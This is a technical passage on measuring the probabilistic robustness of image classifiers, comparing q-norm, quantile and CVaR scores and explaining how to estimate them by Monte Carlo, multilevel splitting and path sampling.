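| Probability v | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Quantile, ρ = 1% | CVaR, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10^−9 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0 | 10^−7 |
| 10^−50 | 10^−5 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0 | 10^−48 |
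| 10^−500 | 10^−50 | 10^−5 | 0.32 | 0 | 10^−498 |

The q-norm depends on the logarithm of v, while CVaR depends on v itself. For a region of probability v = 10^−50, CVaR would need a tail fraction of about 3 × 10^−50 to give the region the same weight as the q-norm does at q = 100.

A region can contribute more than half of the average of L^q while the q-norm is still far below M. If the loss outside the region is b, this happens once q exceeds roughly log(1/v)/log(M/b). With M = 10, b = 0.05 and v = 10^−9, the threshold is q ≈ 3.9, where the q-norm is only 0.06.

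Some harmful regions are large enough to matter at ordinary values of ρ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) estimates, for each CIFAR-10 test image, the probability that a random Gaussian perturbation causes an error. Even networks trained on noise made many errors around most of the images. But the regions that a gradient search finds can be far smaller, mainly because of the number of dimensions.

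### A linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions

A linear classifier can be worked out by hand. It predicts one of two classes from the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, and a perturbation δ shifts f by w·δ. Let all 3,072 weights equal 1, and let μ be uniform over the box of radius ε.

The worst perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction and shifts the output by 3,072ε. Under random noise, each coordinate has mean zero and variance ε²/3. The variances add up to 1,024ε², so the random shift has a standard deviation of 32ε. The worst shift is therefore 3,072/32 = 96 standard deviations. (In d dimensions the ratio is √(3d).)

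A sum of so many independent terms is close to normally distributed, so its 99% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.4% of the worst shift. Lowering ρ from 1% to one in a million raises the quantile only to 4.75 standard deviations, or 5.0% of the worst shift.

An image whose output is 100ε on the correct side of zero passes at ρ = 1% and even at ρ = 0.1%, because random noise causes an error only if it produces a harmful shift of more than 3.1 standard deviations, which happens with probability 0.09%. But an attacker needs to move each coordinate by only 3.3% of the box radius, which is about a quarter of one color level if the radius is eight levels.

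Half of the worst shift is 48 standard deviations away, too far out for the normal approximation. Chernoff's bound works better here. Let U = δ/ε for a single coordinate, which is uniform between −1 and 1. A harmful shift of at least half the maximum means that the average of 3,072 such variables is at least 1/2, and for any θ > 0

P(average ≥ 1/2) ≤ [ e^(−θ/2) · E e^(θU) ]^3072, with E e^(θU) = sinh(θ)/θ.

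The bound is tightest where coth θ − 1/θ = 1/2, which gives θ ≈ 1.797. There, sinh(θ)/θ is 1.632 and its logarithm is 0.490. Each dimension contributes 0.898 − 0.490 ≈ 0.4086 to the exponent, so 3,072 dimensions contribute 1,255. The probability is therefore at most e^(−1255), or about 10^−545. A sharper approximation lowers it by only a further factor of about 100.

For this region v^(1/q) is e^(−12.55), or 3.5 in a million, at q = 100. At q = 1,000 it is e^(−1.255), or 0.285.

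The q-norm also includes smaller shifts, which are far more probable. If the loss is the size of the shift for harmful shifts and zero for all others, the q-norm is 0.4% of the worst shift at q = 1, 1.9% at q = 10, 6.3% at q = 100 and 20% at q = 1,000. It reaches half of the worst shift at a q of about 8,000. At large q the percentage depends almost entirely on the ratio q/d, so larger images need a larger q to reach the same percentage.

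*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) divides the box radius at which random noise changes the label with a given small probability by the smallest radius at which any perturbation can change it. For linear classifiers, this ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ (the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length), up to a constant that depends on the chosen probability. ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is largest for equal weights, where it is √d, and is about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction. It is 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel value, and the 99% quantile of the shift is then 98% of the worst shift. In Euclidean balls the ratio does not depend on the weights, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that it is of order √d for every linear classifier.

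Franceschi and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks, which are nonlinear, wherever the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the closest point to the image. They tested it on VGG-19, a large image classifier, by finding the noise level at which 1.5% of random perturbations changed the predicted label. Their bounds held for every noise shape they tried. The theory also predicted that the network would tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, and most images kept their label at three bits per value.

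The relevant dimension is that of the perturbation, which can be much smaller than that of the image. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, Rice and colleagues estimated a q-norm of 2.718 at q = 100 on the box of radius 0.03, about 15% of the highest loss that PGD found. For flips, rotations, rescalings and crops, which take only a handful of parameters, their estimate at the same q was 4.636, or 82% of the highest loss. The 82% figure may be too high, because the highest loss there is only the largest that their sampler encountered. Even so, q = 100 comes much closer to the maximum when the perturbation has few parameters.

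The figures for the box also imply how rare the damaging perturbations are. For an image with a q-norm of 2.718 at q = 100, the share of perturbations with a loss above 9.07, half of the average PGD loss, is at most (2.718/9.07)^100, or about 10^−52. This assumes that the q-norm estimate is accurate. The true share could be larger if the sampler missed regions of high loss.

### Robustness to most perturbations

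Robey and colleagues prove a result that appears to make the quantile very attractive in high dimensions. In their model, the inputs of two classes are normally distributed with means m and −m and standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniformly distributed over a ball of fixed Euclidean radius ε, which is smaller than the length of m. The robust error is one minus the quantile accuracy at ρ.

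For ρ between 0 and 1/2, their Proposition 4.1 gives the best linear classifier. It is the one that would be optimal without perturbations if both class means were closer to the origin by a distance t_ρ. To find t_ρ, slice a cap with a share ρ of the volume off the ball and measure how far the cut lies from the center. At ρ = 0 this distance is the full radius ε. For any fixed ρ above zero it is approximately

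t_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the quantile of the standard normal distribution (2.33 at ρ = 1%).

The gap between the best robust error and the best error on clean inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition and find the same behavior in linear regression.

For example, suppose the two classes are equally common, their means lie at distance 2 from the origin, ε = 1 and d = 3,072. The best clean error is 2.3%. The best robust error is 2.5% at ρ = 1% and 2.8% at ρ = 0.0001%, but 15.9% at ρ = 0.

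Robey and colleagues conclude that robustness to most perturbations is almost free, and that worst-case training pays a high price to guard against a small set of rare events. But the result also supports a less favorable reading, in which robustness to most perturbations is cheap because it asks for so little. With equally common classes, their formula yields the same classifier at every ρ, including zero. The classifier with a robust error of 2.5% at ρ = 1% is the very one with 15.9% at ρ = 0, so all that has changed is the test. Nor does worst-case robustness cost any clean accuracy in this case. The proposition compares a robust error with a clean error, and that gap can be large even when no other classifier would do better on clean inputs. (If one class is more common, the threshold does move with ρ, and there can be a real trade-off.)

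The restriction to fixed ρ also matters, because the ρ that puts the cut halfway between the center and the surface of the ball shrinks exponentially with dimension. It is about (3/4)^(d/2), which is e^(−442) in 3,072 dimensions. Any tail fraction large enough to test by random sampling is therefore on the less demanding side of the transition.

The proposition does not carry over directly to the box used in the experiments, because the proposition keeps the Euclidean radius fixed as d grows. In a box of fixed radius ε, the random shift of a linear classifier with unit-length weights has a standard deviation of ε/√3 in any dimension. The penalty for robustness to most perturbations, at a fixed ρ, then stays roughly constant, while the worst shift can grow like √d. The penalty still becomes small relative to that of worst-case robustness, but it does not vanish.

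Which reading applies again depends on what selects the perturbations. For a camera whose noise follows μ, giving up accuracy to protect against events of probability 10^−192 would be wasteful. If an attacker follows gradients, a test that registers 2.4% of the worst shift provides little evidence of safety.

### Every score is relative to μ

Changing μ can matter more than changing ρ. For the linear classifier with equal weights, with the same box and ρ still at 1%, replacing the independent noise with a random change in brightness raises the 99% quantile of the output shift from 2.4% to 98% of the maximum. The brightness change adds the same amount, uniform between −ε and ε, to every coordinate, so the output shifts by 3,072 times that amount.

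CVaR's guarantee does not protect against this mistake, because it covers only distributions of limited density relative to μ. The brightness changes all lie on a single line through the box, which has zero probability under the uniform distribution, so the guarantee does not cover them for any ρ above zero.

Between these two extremes, the outcome depends on how the noise lines up with the classifier. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its total variance is 1, Franceschi and colleagues show that the ratio of random to worst-case robustness is of order ‖w‖₂/‖Σ^(1/2)w‖₂. This expression equals √d for independent noise that is equally strong in all coordinates, and 1 if all the noise points along w. They also tested VGG-19 with noise only on nearly white pixels. The ratio mostly stayed between √d/2 and 2√d, as they had predicted for typical directions, but it exceeded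 2√d on some images with many white pixels. They suggest that this happens because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise is not random with respect to the classifier's boundary.

A tester should therefore take μ from the application, for example from sensor measurements. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* objects that such evidence is often unavailable and that researchers use uniform and Gaussian noise mainly as illustrations. It instead proposes searching a set of admissible distributions and scoring each input by the lowest probability of a correct answer under any of them.

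The score in this definition depends mostly on the admissible set. If the set includes every distribution on the box, some of them put all their probability on a single adversarial example, so the score equals worst-case accuracy. If it contains only one distribution, the score is the ordinary probability of a correct answer under that distribution. CVaR of the zero-one loss can also be written this way, because its dual form is the largest expected loss over a set of distributions.

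The practical method uses mixtures of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussian distributions. It works as follows:

1. Small neural networks produce the weights, means and covariances of the mixture. In different versions these can depend on the image, on its label, on both or on neither.
2. The method draws a perturbation from the mixture in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarges it to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and squeezes it into the box.
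3. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit. The classifier itself does not change.
4. The final score is the share of random draws from the trained mixture that the classifier gets right, on test images that it classifies correctly without noise.

For ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, the versions with seven Gaussians gave the following percentages of correct answers.

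| Perturbations | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

The learned distributions are harder than uniform noise and much easier than PGD. The same order held for all twelve combinations of four networks and three data sets at radius 16/255. The largest drops were on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where ResNet-18 scored 95.17% under uniform noise and 53.20% under the learned distribution.

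These estimates are less conservative than the definition requires. The distributions that may depend on the image include those that are the same for all images, so the minimum over the larger set cannot be higher. Yet at radius 16/255 the estimate is 84.17% when the distribution may depend on the image and 73.25% when it may not. The search over image-dependent distributions must therefore have overestimated the minimum by at least 10.9 percentage points. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate.

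Its other experiments also suggest that lower scores are possible. In a small test with three Gaussians, training for 500 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100 lowered the score from 39% to 25%. When the mixture generated perturbations at full image size, one version's score fell to 36.92%, but the main experiments omit this variant because it needed a lot of computation and was unstable. So although a low score proves that a damaging distribution exists, a high score may only mean that the search was too weak to find one.

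This matters when the method compares classifiers. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 95.59% of its correct answers under the learned distribution at radius 16/255, and a standard one kept 76.29%. But the adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean images (72.42% against 87.72%). Out of all test images, it kept 72.3% correct under uniform noise, against 85.3% for the standard network, and 69.2% against 66.9% under the learned distribution. Changing μ therefore reversed the order, although the score is a plain mean in both cases. However, the method took its image features from standard networks even when it tested adversarially trained ones, which may have made the search weaker against them. A lead of about two points could easily disappear under a better search.

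*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* also compares its score with the q-norm and argues that the two are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10 its score was 0.76, while a rescaled q-norm ranged from 0.18 to 0.91 depending on q. These numbers are weak evidence, since the score is a share of correct answers and the q-norm is a loss. The better argument is that raising q puts more weight on high losses under a given μ, whereas the new score allows for μ itself being wrong.

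### The scale of the logits

The scores also depend on the choice of loss function. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged, as Croce and Hein point out, but multiplying them by a constant does not. A positive multiplier keeps every prediction the same, so the same perturbations cause errors, but it changes the loss distribution and with it the q-norm, the quantile and CVaR.

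Rescaling a classifier's logits can reverse a ranking. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the correct logit minus the other one. Suppose classifier C has z = 4 on 99% of perturbations and z = −4 on the other 1%, while classifier D has z = 1 on all of them. At q = 2, C scores 0.402 and D scores 0.313, so D ranks first because lower is better. Halving C's logits lowers its score to 0.247, so C now ranks first, although it still misclassifies the same 1% of perturbations.

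Shrinking the logits reduces the loss on confident errors and increases it on confident correct answers. As the logits approach zero, every loss on a ten-class problem approaches log 10, about 2.30. Dividing the logits of the standard network that Rice and colleagues tested by a very large number would therefore bring both its mean loss and its PGD loss close to 2.30 without correcting any errors. The gap between the mean and maximum loss thus partly measures confidence.

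*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) finds that adversarially trained networks tend to be less over-confident than standard ones. When such a network has a lower cross-entropy at high q, it may be making fewer errors, making them with less confidence, or both.

One remedy is a loss that does not depend on scale. Croce and Hein designed one for their attacks, the difference of logits ratio:

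DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant cancels out, and so does adding one. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for correct predictions, however, and the q-norm requires losses that are never negative. Adding 1 would solve that problem, but the q-norm can rank classifiers differently after the addition of a constant, so the size of the constant would become one more setting to justify.

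The zero-one loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the predictions. Quantile accuracy, the error probability p and the zero-one q-norm p^(1/q) are therefore the same at any logit scale. However, the zero-one loss has no useful gradient to guide a search for rare errors. Someone who needs cross-entropy for that reason can rescale each network's logits to minimize its loss on clean held-out images before comparing the scores. This removes arbitrary differences in scale, but a single multiplier cannot correct confidence that varies between perturbations.

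## Estimating the scores from random samples

The averages that define the q-norm and CVaR are integrals over thousands of dimensions, and for a neural network they have no closed form. The simplest way to estimate them is Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws m perturbations independently from μ, runs the classifier on each, and uses the m losses in place of the full loss distribution.

With the losses sorted from largest to smallest, L_(1) ≥ L_(2) ≥ … ≥ L_(m), the estimates for one input are:

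- **q-norm:** ( (1/m) Σ L_i^q )^(1/q).
- **Quantile:** the loss in position ⌊ρm⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 100 draws and ρ = 1%, this is the second-largest loss.
- **CVaR:** the mean of the ρm largest losses. If ρm is not a whole number, the last loss counts in part. For 50 draws and ρ = 5%, the estimate is the two largest losses plus half of the third, divided by 2.5. If ρm is below 1, the estimate is simply the largest loss.
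- **Quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ):** the input passes if the classifier makes at most ρm errors.

The CVaR estimate equals the minimum of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula on the sample, which is how Mhammedi and colleagues define the estimate.

### The ceiling on the sampled q-norm

The sum of the L_i^q is at least L_(1)^q, because it includes that term, and at most m times L_(1)^q. Dividing by m and taking the root gives

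m^(−1/q) · L_(1) ≤ sample q-norm ≤ L_(1).

As q grows, m^(−1/q) tends to 1 and the estimate approaches the largest sampled loss. The estimate can't exceed that loss, although the true q-norm keeps rising toward the maximum over the box.

The estimates that Rice and colleagues published for their standard CIFAR-10 network show this ceiling. They used m = 500, so m^(−1/q) is 0.940 at q = 100 and 0.994 at q = 1,000. If a single draw dominates the sum for each image, the ratio of the two estimates should be 0.940/0.994 = 0.946. The reported estimates are 1.153 and 1.216, a ratio of 0.948. The factor m^(−1/q) is the same for every image, so the inequality also holds for averages over images, and the largest sampled loss must have averaged between 1.216 and about 1.224. No value of q could have produced an estimate above 1.224 from these draws, while PGD found an average loss of 18.142.

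For their standard MNIST network, with 2,000 draws per image, the predicted ratio is 0.934 and the actual ratio is 0.937. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is an exception, with a ratio of 0.976. Its losses hardly vary over the box, so many draws contribute to the sum even at q = 100. The mean loss is 0.733, and the largest sampled loss averages at most 0.766.

The ceiling is less of a problem when perturbations have few parameters. For flips, rotations, rescalings and crops, the largest of 500 sampled losses averaged about 69% of the highest loss that Rice and colleagues found by any method, compared with 7% on the box.

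The largest sampled loss limits the estimate, and it grows slowly with the number of draws. For the previous section's linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, with the size of a harmful shift as the loss, the largest of 500 random shifts averages about 3.0 standard deviations. The sample q-norm at q = 100 is then about 3.0% of the worst shift, while the true value is 6.3%. A million draws raise the estimate only to about 4.4%. The true value depends mostly on shifts of around ten standard deviations, and the probability of drawing a shift at least that large is about 10^−23.

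### Why the estimates are too low on average

The average of the sampled L_i^q is an unbiased estimate of E[L^q]. But the q-th root is strictly concave for q above 1, so by Jensen's inequality the sample q-norm is too low on average unless the loss is constant.

For CVaR, the bias comes from the minimum in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At any fixed threshold a, the sample version of a + E[max(L − a, 0)]/ρ is unbiased. But the estimator is the minimum of this sample version over a, and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values, so the estimate is too low on average.

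The biases can be large for classifier A from the earlier comparison, which has a loss of 10 on 0.1% of perturbations, 1 on 9.9% and 0.1 on the rest. With 500 draws, there is a 61% chance that none has a loss of 10.

| Score of classifier A | True value | Average estimate, m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| q-norm, q = 10 | 5.01 | 2.63 |
| CVaR, ρ = 1% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.1% | 10 | 4.54 |

CVaR at ρ = 1% has almost no bias here, but its estimate for a single image varies widely. It is 1.0 in 61% of cases, 2.8 in 30% and usually 4.6 in the rest. Averaging over a test set reduces this variation. If A had the same loss distribution on 10,000 images, the average estimate would have a standard error of 0.013. Averaging does not reduce the bias of the q-norm estimate, which would average about 2.63 however many images the test set contained.

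The sample quantile also tends to be low. If the loss has a continuous distribution, the share of perturbations with a loss above the j-th largest of m sampled losses averages j/(m + 1). For 100 draws and ρ = 1%, the estimate is the second-largest sampled loss. On average, 2/101 of perturbations have a larger loss, which is about twice the intended 1%.

Large overestimates of the q-norm are unlikely at high q. By Markov's inequality, the sample average of L^q exceeds 20 times its expected value with probability at most 5%. With 95% confidence, the true q-norm is therefore at least 0.05^(1/q) times the estimate, or 74% of the estimate at q = 10 and 97% at q = 100. So a high estimate from plain sampling is good evidence that the q-norm is high, but a low estimate doesn't reliably show that it is low.

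### Counting errors for quantile accuracy

An input passes ProbAcc(0.01) on 100 draws if the classifier makes at most one error. An input with a true error probability of 2% should fail, but the chance of no errors is 0.98^100 = 13.3% and the chance of exactly one is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99 = 27.1%, so it passes about 40% of the time.

| True error probability | Passes with 100 draws (at most 1 error) | Passes with 1,000 draws (at most 10 errors) |
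|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 58% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 3% | 19% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 4% | below 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 perturbations per test image throughout their benchmark. Robey and colleagues also report 100 per image for MNIST in their appendix, but list no separate number for their other data sets.

This matters more when more inputs have error probabilities near the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues report ProbAcc at 5% and 1% for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and the difference implies that 3.7% of correctly classified images had between two and five errors in 100 draws. For a network trained with PGD, the share was 0.7%. Many of those images could change from fail to pass on a new set of draws, so ProbAcc(0.01) is less certain for the standard network.

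A tester who wants evidence that a particular input has an error probability below 1% needs a stricter rule. If the probability were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no errors in m draws would be at most 0.99^m. That bound first falls below 5% at m = 299, so 299 draws without an error give 95% confidence. If the rule allows one error, the same confidence requires 473 draws. After 100 draws, the 95% upper limit on the error probability is 3.0% with no errors and 4.7% with one.

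For a small tail fraction ρ, about 3/ρ error-free draws are needed, which is 2,995 for ρ = 0.1% and three million for ρ of one in a million. At ρ = 1%, only about 300 are needed. By comparison, Rice and colleagues computed 500 gradients per image in their PGD attack on CIFAR-10, taking 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

However, the stricter rule estimates ProbAcc poorly because it rejects many inputs that should pass. An input with an error probability of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no errors in 299 draws. Keeping the ρm rule and increasing m gives a better estimate of the share of passing inputs.

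### Confidence bounds for quantiles and CVaR

The same counting gives bounds for the quantile score of any loss. The j-th largest sampled loss is below the true quantile only if fewer than j draws fall in the worst fraction ρ. For a continuous loss, the number that fall there has a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability ρ. (Ties only make the resulting bounds more cautious.)

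With 1,000 draws and ρ = 1%, about ten draws should fall in the worst 1%. The probability of three or fewer is 1.0%, and the probability of 17 or more is 2.6%. The true quantile therefore lies between the 17th-largest and the fourth-largest loss with at least 96% confidence. With 299 draws, the largest loss is an upper bound on the true quantile with 95% confidence. With 100 draws, the largest loss is below the true quantile 37% of the time.

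Estimating CVaR needs an extra assumption, because the loss could be arbitrarily large on perturbations that the sample missed. For example, a loss of a billion on one perturbation in a billion would add 100 to CVaR at ρ = 1%, but no sample of realistic size would include that perturbation.

For losses between 0 and 1, Mhammedi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the sample CVaR can fall short of the true value C. Write λ = log(1/δ). With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the shortfall is no more than

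max{ √(12Cλ/(5ρm)), 3λ/(ρm) } + C · ( √(λ/(2ρm)) + λ/(3ρm) ).

The number of draws, m, appears only in the product ρm, the expected number of draws in the tail. For 95% confidence, λ is 3.69. At ρ = 1%, the term 3λ/(ρm) is above 1, the largest possible loss, when m is below about 1,100, so the bound is uninformative for samples that small. If the true CVaR is 0.5, the bound on the shortfall is 0.28 with 10,000 draws and 0.028 with a million.

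For the zero-one loss, counting errors gives a tighter bound on CVaR than the general bound does. The CVaR of this loss is the smaller of 1 and p/ρ, where p is the probability of error. If 2,995 draws produce no errors, p is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so CVaR at ρ = 1% is below 0.1. The general bound for the same sample is 0.59.

The tester has no usable upper limit on cross-entropy, since PGD bounds its maximum only from below. Mhammedi and colleagues also prove bounds for unbounded losses whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal or exponential distribution. To use these bounds, the tester must know the scale of the tail in advance and can't estimate it from a sample with no draws in the worst region.

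### Probabilities too small for plain sampling

Engineers who study rare failures use samplers that approach the dangerous region in stages, and Webb and colleagues adapted one of them, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks. It measures how close a perturbation is to causing an error by the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, which becomes positive at an error. The procedure is as follows:

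1. Draw N perturbations from μ and keep the tenth that are closest to an error. The lowest value among them becomes the new level.
2. Copy the kept perturbations at random until there are N again.
3. Move each copy many times by small random steps that preserve μ, and reject any step that falls below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

A failure probability of 10^−10 thus becomes ten successive events, each with probability one in ten. Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, in about three seconds per run. Plain sampling took about three minutes per run and missed eight of them, even with ten billion draws per property.

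The estimate is unbiased only if the moves in the third step produce independent samples. Webb and colleagues needed more moves on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, up to 2,000 per stage. Keeping half of the perturbations at each stage instead of a tenth introduced a bias. The method returns zero once its estimate falls below a preset minimum, so that it stops even if no errors exist. Any error it finds proves that the classifier can fail, but errors may still exist when it returns zero.

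*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) replaces only the perturbation furthest from an error at each step. For an error probability p, the number of steps grows with log(1/p), while plain sampling needs draws in proportion to 1/p. To test whether p is below 10^−10, with a 1% risk of wrongly accepting the classifier, the method needs at most 64 steps with N = 2, or about 3,200 network evaluations at the typical setting of about 50 per step. Plain sampling would need 46 billion error-free draws.

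Tit and colleagues say their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, partly because it accepts less precision. With N = 2, an estimate of a probability near 10^−10 is typically off by a factor of 30, even if every new perturbation is independent. This is precise enough for a yes-or-no test against a very low threshold. Webb and colleagues use ten stages with N = 10,000, which would give an error of about 10% with the same independence.

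The same procedure can estimate a quantile if it ranks perturbations by loss and stops at a chosen probability ρ instead of at an error. Let L_k be the lowest loss at step k. A theorem used by Tit and colleagues implies that, under ideal sampling, −log P(L > L_k) has mean k/N and standard deviation √k/N. The tester runs about N log(1/ρ) steps and takes the current L_k as the quantile. With ρ equal to one in a million and N = 100, this takes 1,382 steps, and the true share of perturbations with a loss above L_k is within a factor of about two of ρ, with 95% confidence. At 50 network evaluations per step, the procedure needs about 69,000 evaluations, while plain sampling would need around seven million draws for similar precision. The perturbations that remain after the last step are samples from the worst fraction ρ, so their mean loss estimates CVaR.

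All of these methods treat the network as a black box. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) adds gradients from backpropagation. Path sampling for the q-norm also uses gradients and moves toward high losses in stages.

### When plain sampling is enough

Plain sampling with m draws works if the perturbations that dominate the score have a combined probability v well above 1/m. About mv of the draws then land on these perturbations, and the relative error in their contribution is roughly 1/√(mv), or 32% for ten such draws and 10% for a hundred.

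For quantile accuracy and the quantile, v is about ρ, so ρm should be at least ten and preferably more. The usual 100 draws at ρ = 1% give only ρm = 1. CVaR can require a larger sample, because a small part of the tail may contribute most of the tail's mean. At ρ = 1%, the 0.1% of perturbations with a loss of 10 account for more than half of A's CVaR.

For the q-norm, v depends on both q and the classifier. If the largest draw supplies most of Σ L_i^q, the sample is too small. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the sample is large enough. In the 61% of samples where A shows no loss of 10, about 50 draws with a loss of 1 contribute equally to the sum, so the sample passes.

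A PGD attack gives a better check. At 95% confidence, a region that m draws have missed can still have a probability of up to about 3/m. If the loss there is as high as the PGD loss M, the region alone would give a q-norm of M(3/m)^(1/q). The average PGD loss for the standard network of Rice and colleagues is 18.142. For an image with that loss and 500 draws, the formula gives 0.11 at q = 1, 10.9 at q = 10 and 17.2 at q = 100. The q = 1 value is tolerable next to a mean loss of 0.453. Reducing the q = 10 value to 0.1 would take about 10^23 draws, so at that exponent plain sampling can suggest but not establish that the q-norm is low.

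## Estimating the q-norm by path sampling

At high q, nearly all of the average of L^q can come from perturbations that μ almost never produces. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations from a series of distributions that starts at μ and gives increasing weight to high losses. The geometric mean of the losses along this path estimates the q-norm.

### The derivation

Fix one input and assume that its loss L(δ) is positive everywhere. For an exponent t between 0 and q, define the function

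p̃(δ | t) = L(δ)^t μ(δ).

This is an unnormalized density, which means that it is never negative but need not integrate to 1. Its integral is

z(t) = ∫ L(δ)^t μ(δ) dδ = E_μ[L^t],

and dividing by z(t) turns it into a proper probability density p(δ | t). At t = 0 this density is μ. As t grows it shifts toward high losses. At t = 100, for example, a perturbation with a 10% higher loss gains a factor of 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

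The q-norm is z(q)^(1/q), so the task is to find the normalizing constant z(q). Standard samplers can draw from p(δ | t) without knowing z(t), but they do not return z(t) either. The slope of its logarithm is easier to estimate:

d/dt log z(t) = z′(t) / z(t)

= (1/z(t)) ∫ L(δ)^t log L(δ) μ(δ) dδ

= E_δ∼p(·|t) [ log L(δ) ].

The first line uses the chain rule. The second moves the derivative inside the integral, where the derivative of L^t with respect to t is L^t log L. The third holds because L^t μ / z(t) is the density p(δ | t). *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (2020) gives a condition for the second line, which is that the integral of the derivative's absolute value stays below a fixed bound for all t. This condition holds here if the loss is bounded on the box and |log L| has a finite mean under μ.

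Write g(t) for the expected log loss in the last line. Since z(0) = 1, its logarithm is zero, and integrating from 0 to q gives log z(q). Dividing by q then gives

log ‖L‖_q = (1/q) ∫_0^q g(t) dt.

The right-hand side is the average of g between 0 and q. It is therefore the expected log loss of a perturbation drawn in two stages, first t uniformly between 0 and q, then δ from p(δ | t). Replacing the expectation with an average over m draws and taking the exponential gives the estimator of Rice and colleagues:

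exp( (1/m) Σ log L(δ_i) ) = ( L(δ_1) · L(δ_2) · … · L(δ_m) )^(1/m).

No loss is raised to the power q in this formula. The exponent enters only through the distributions that supply the draws.

The method is much older than its use on classifiers. Physicists call it thermodynamic integration and use it to compute the difference in free energy between two systems. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, generalized it for a wide statistical audience and named it path sampling. They report that Yosihiko Ogata had apparently rediscovered it in 1989, and that they too had developed it independently. Most of the evidence about its errors comes from Bayesian statistics, where the likelihood of the data replaces the loss and t runs from 0 to 1.

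### The algorithm and its samplers

Rice and colleagues use the evenly spaced grid t_i = q(i − 1)/(m − 1), which runs from 0 to q, and take one draw at each grid point. They draw with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move a point by random steps designed to leave a chosen distribution unchanged. The algorithm for one input is:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation.
2. For each t_i in increasing order, move the perturbation with a sampler for p(δ | t_i), starting from where the previous move ended, and record the loss.
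3. Return the geometric mean of the m recorded losses.

In *Computing Bayes Factors Using Thermodynamic Integration*, Lartillot and Philippe (2006) used the same design, a single chain with t moving steadily, to compare models of protein evolution. They first let the chain settle at the starting value of t.

For perturbations in a box, the sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats δ as the position of a particle with a momentum v, and gives the particle low potential energy where the target density is high. With a uniform μ, the total energy inside the box is, up to a constant,

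H(δ, v) = −t log L(δ) + ‖v‖² / (2σ²).

(The formula that Rice and colleagues print for H lacks the 2 and has the wrong sign on log μ, but their text defines both kinds of energy correctly.) One HMC move goes as follows:

1. Draw each coordinate of v from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Take K leapfrog steps of size α. Each one adds (α/2) · t ∇log L(δ) to v, then adds αv/σ² to δ, then adds (α/2) · t ∇log L(δ) to v again, with the gradient at the new position.
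3. Whenever a coordinate crosses a wall of the box, reflect it. A value δ_i above ε becomes 2ε − δ_i, a value below −ε becomes −2ε − δ_i, and the momentum in that coordinate changes sign. Repeat until the coordinate is inside.
4. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in energy over the K steps. After a rejection, the perturbation stays where it was and its loss counts again.

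Exact motion would conserve H, so the sampler would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps have a finite size, so they conserve H only approximately, and the acceptance step corrects for the error. The sampler needs to reflect perturbations at the walls because clipping them, as PGD does, would pile them up on the walls, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution.

The sampler follows the gradient of log L rather than L, which helps with confident networks. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability near 1, cross-entropy is close to e^(−z), where z is the correct logit minus the largest other logit. The gradient of L is then tiny, but log L is close to −z, so its gradient is still useful. This advantage disappears if the loss rounds to exactly zero.

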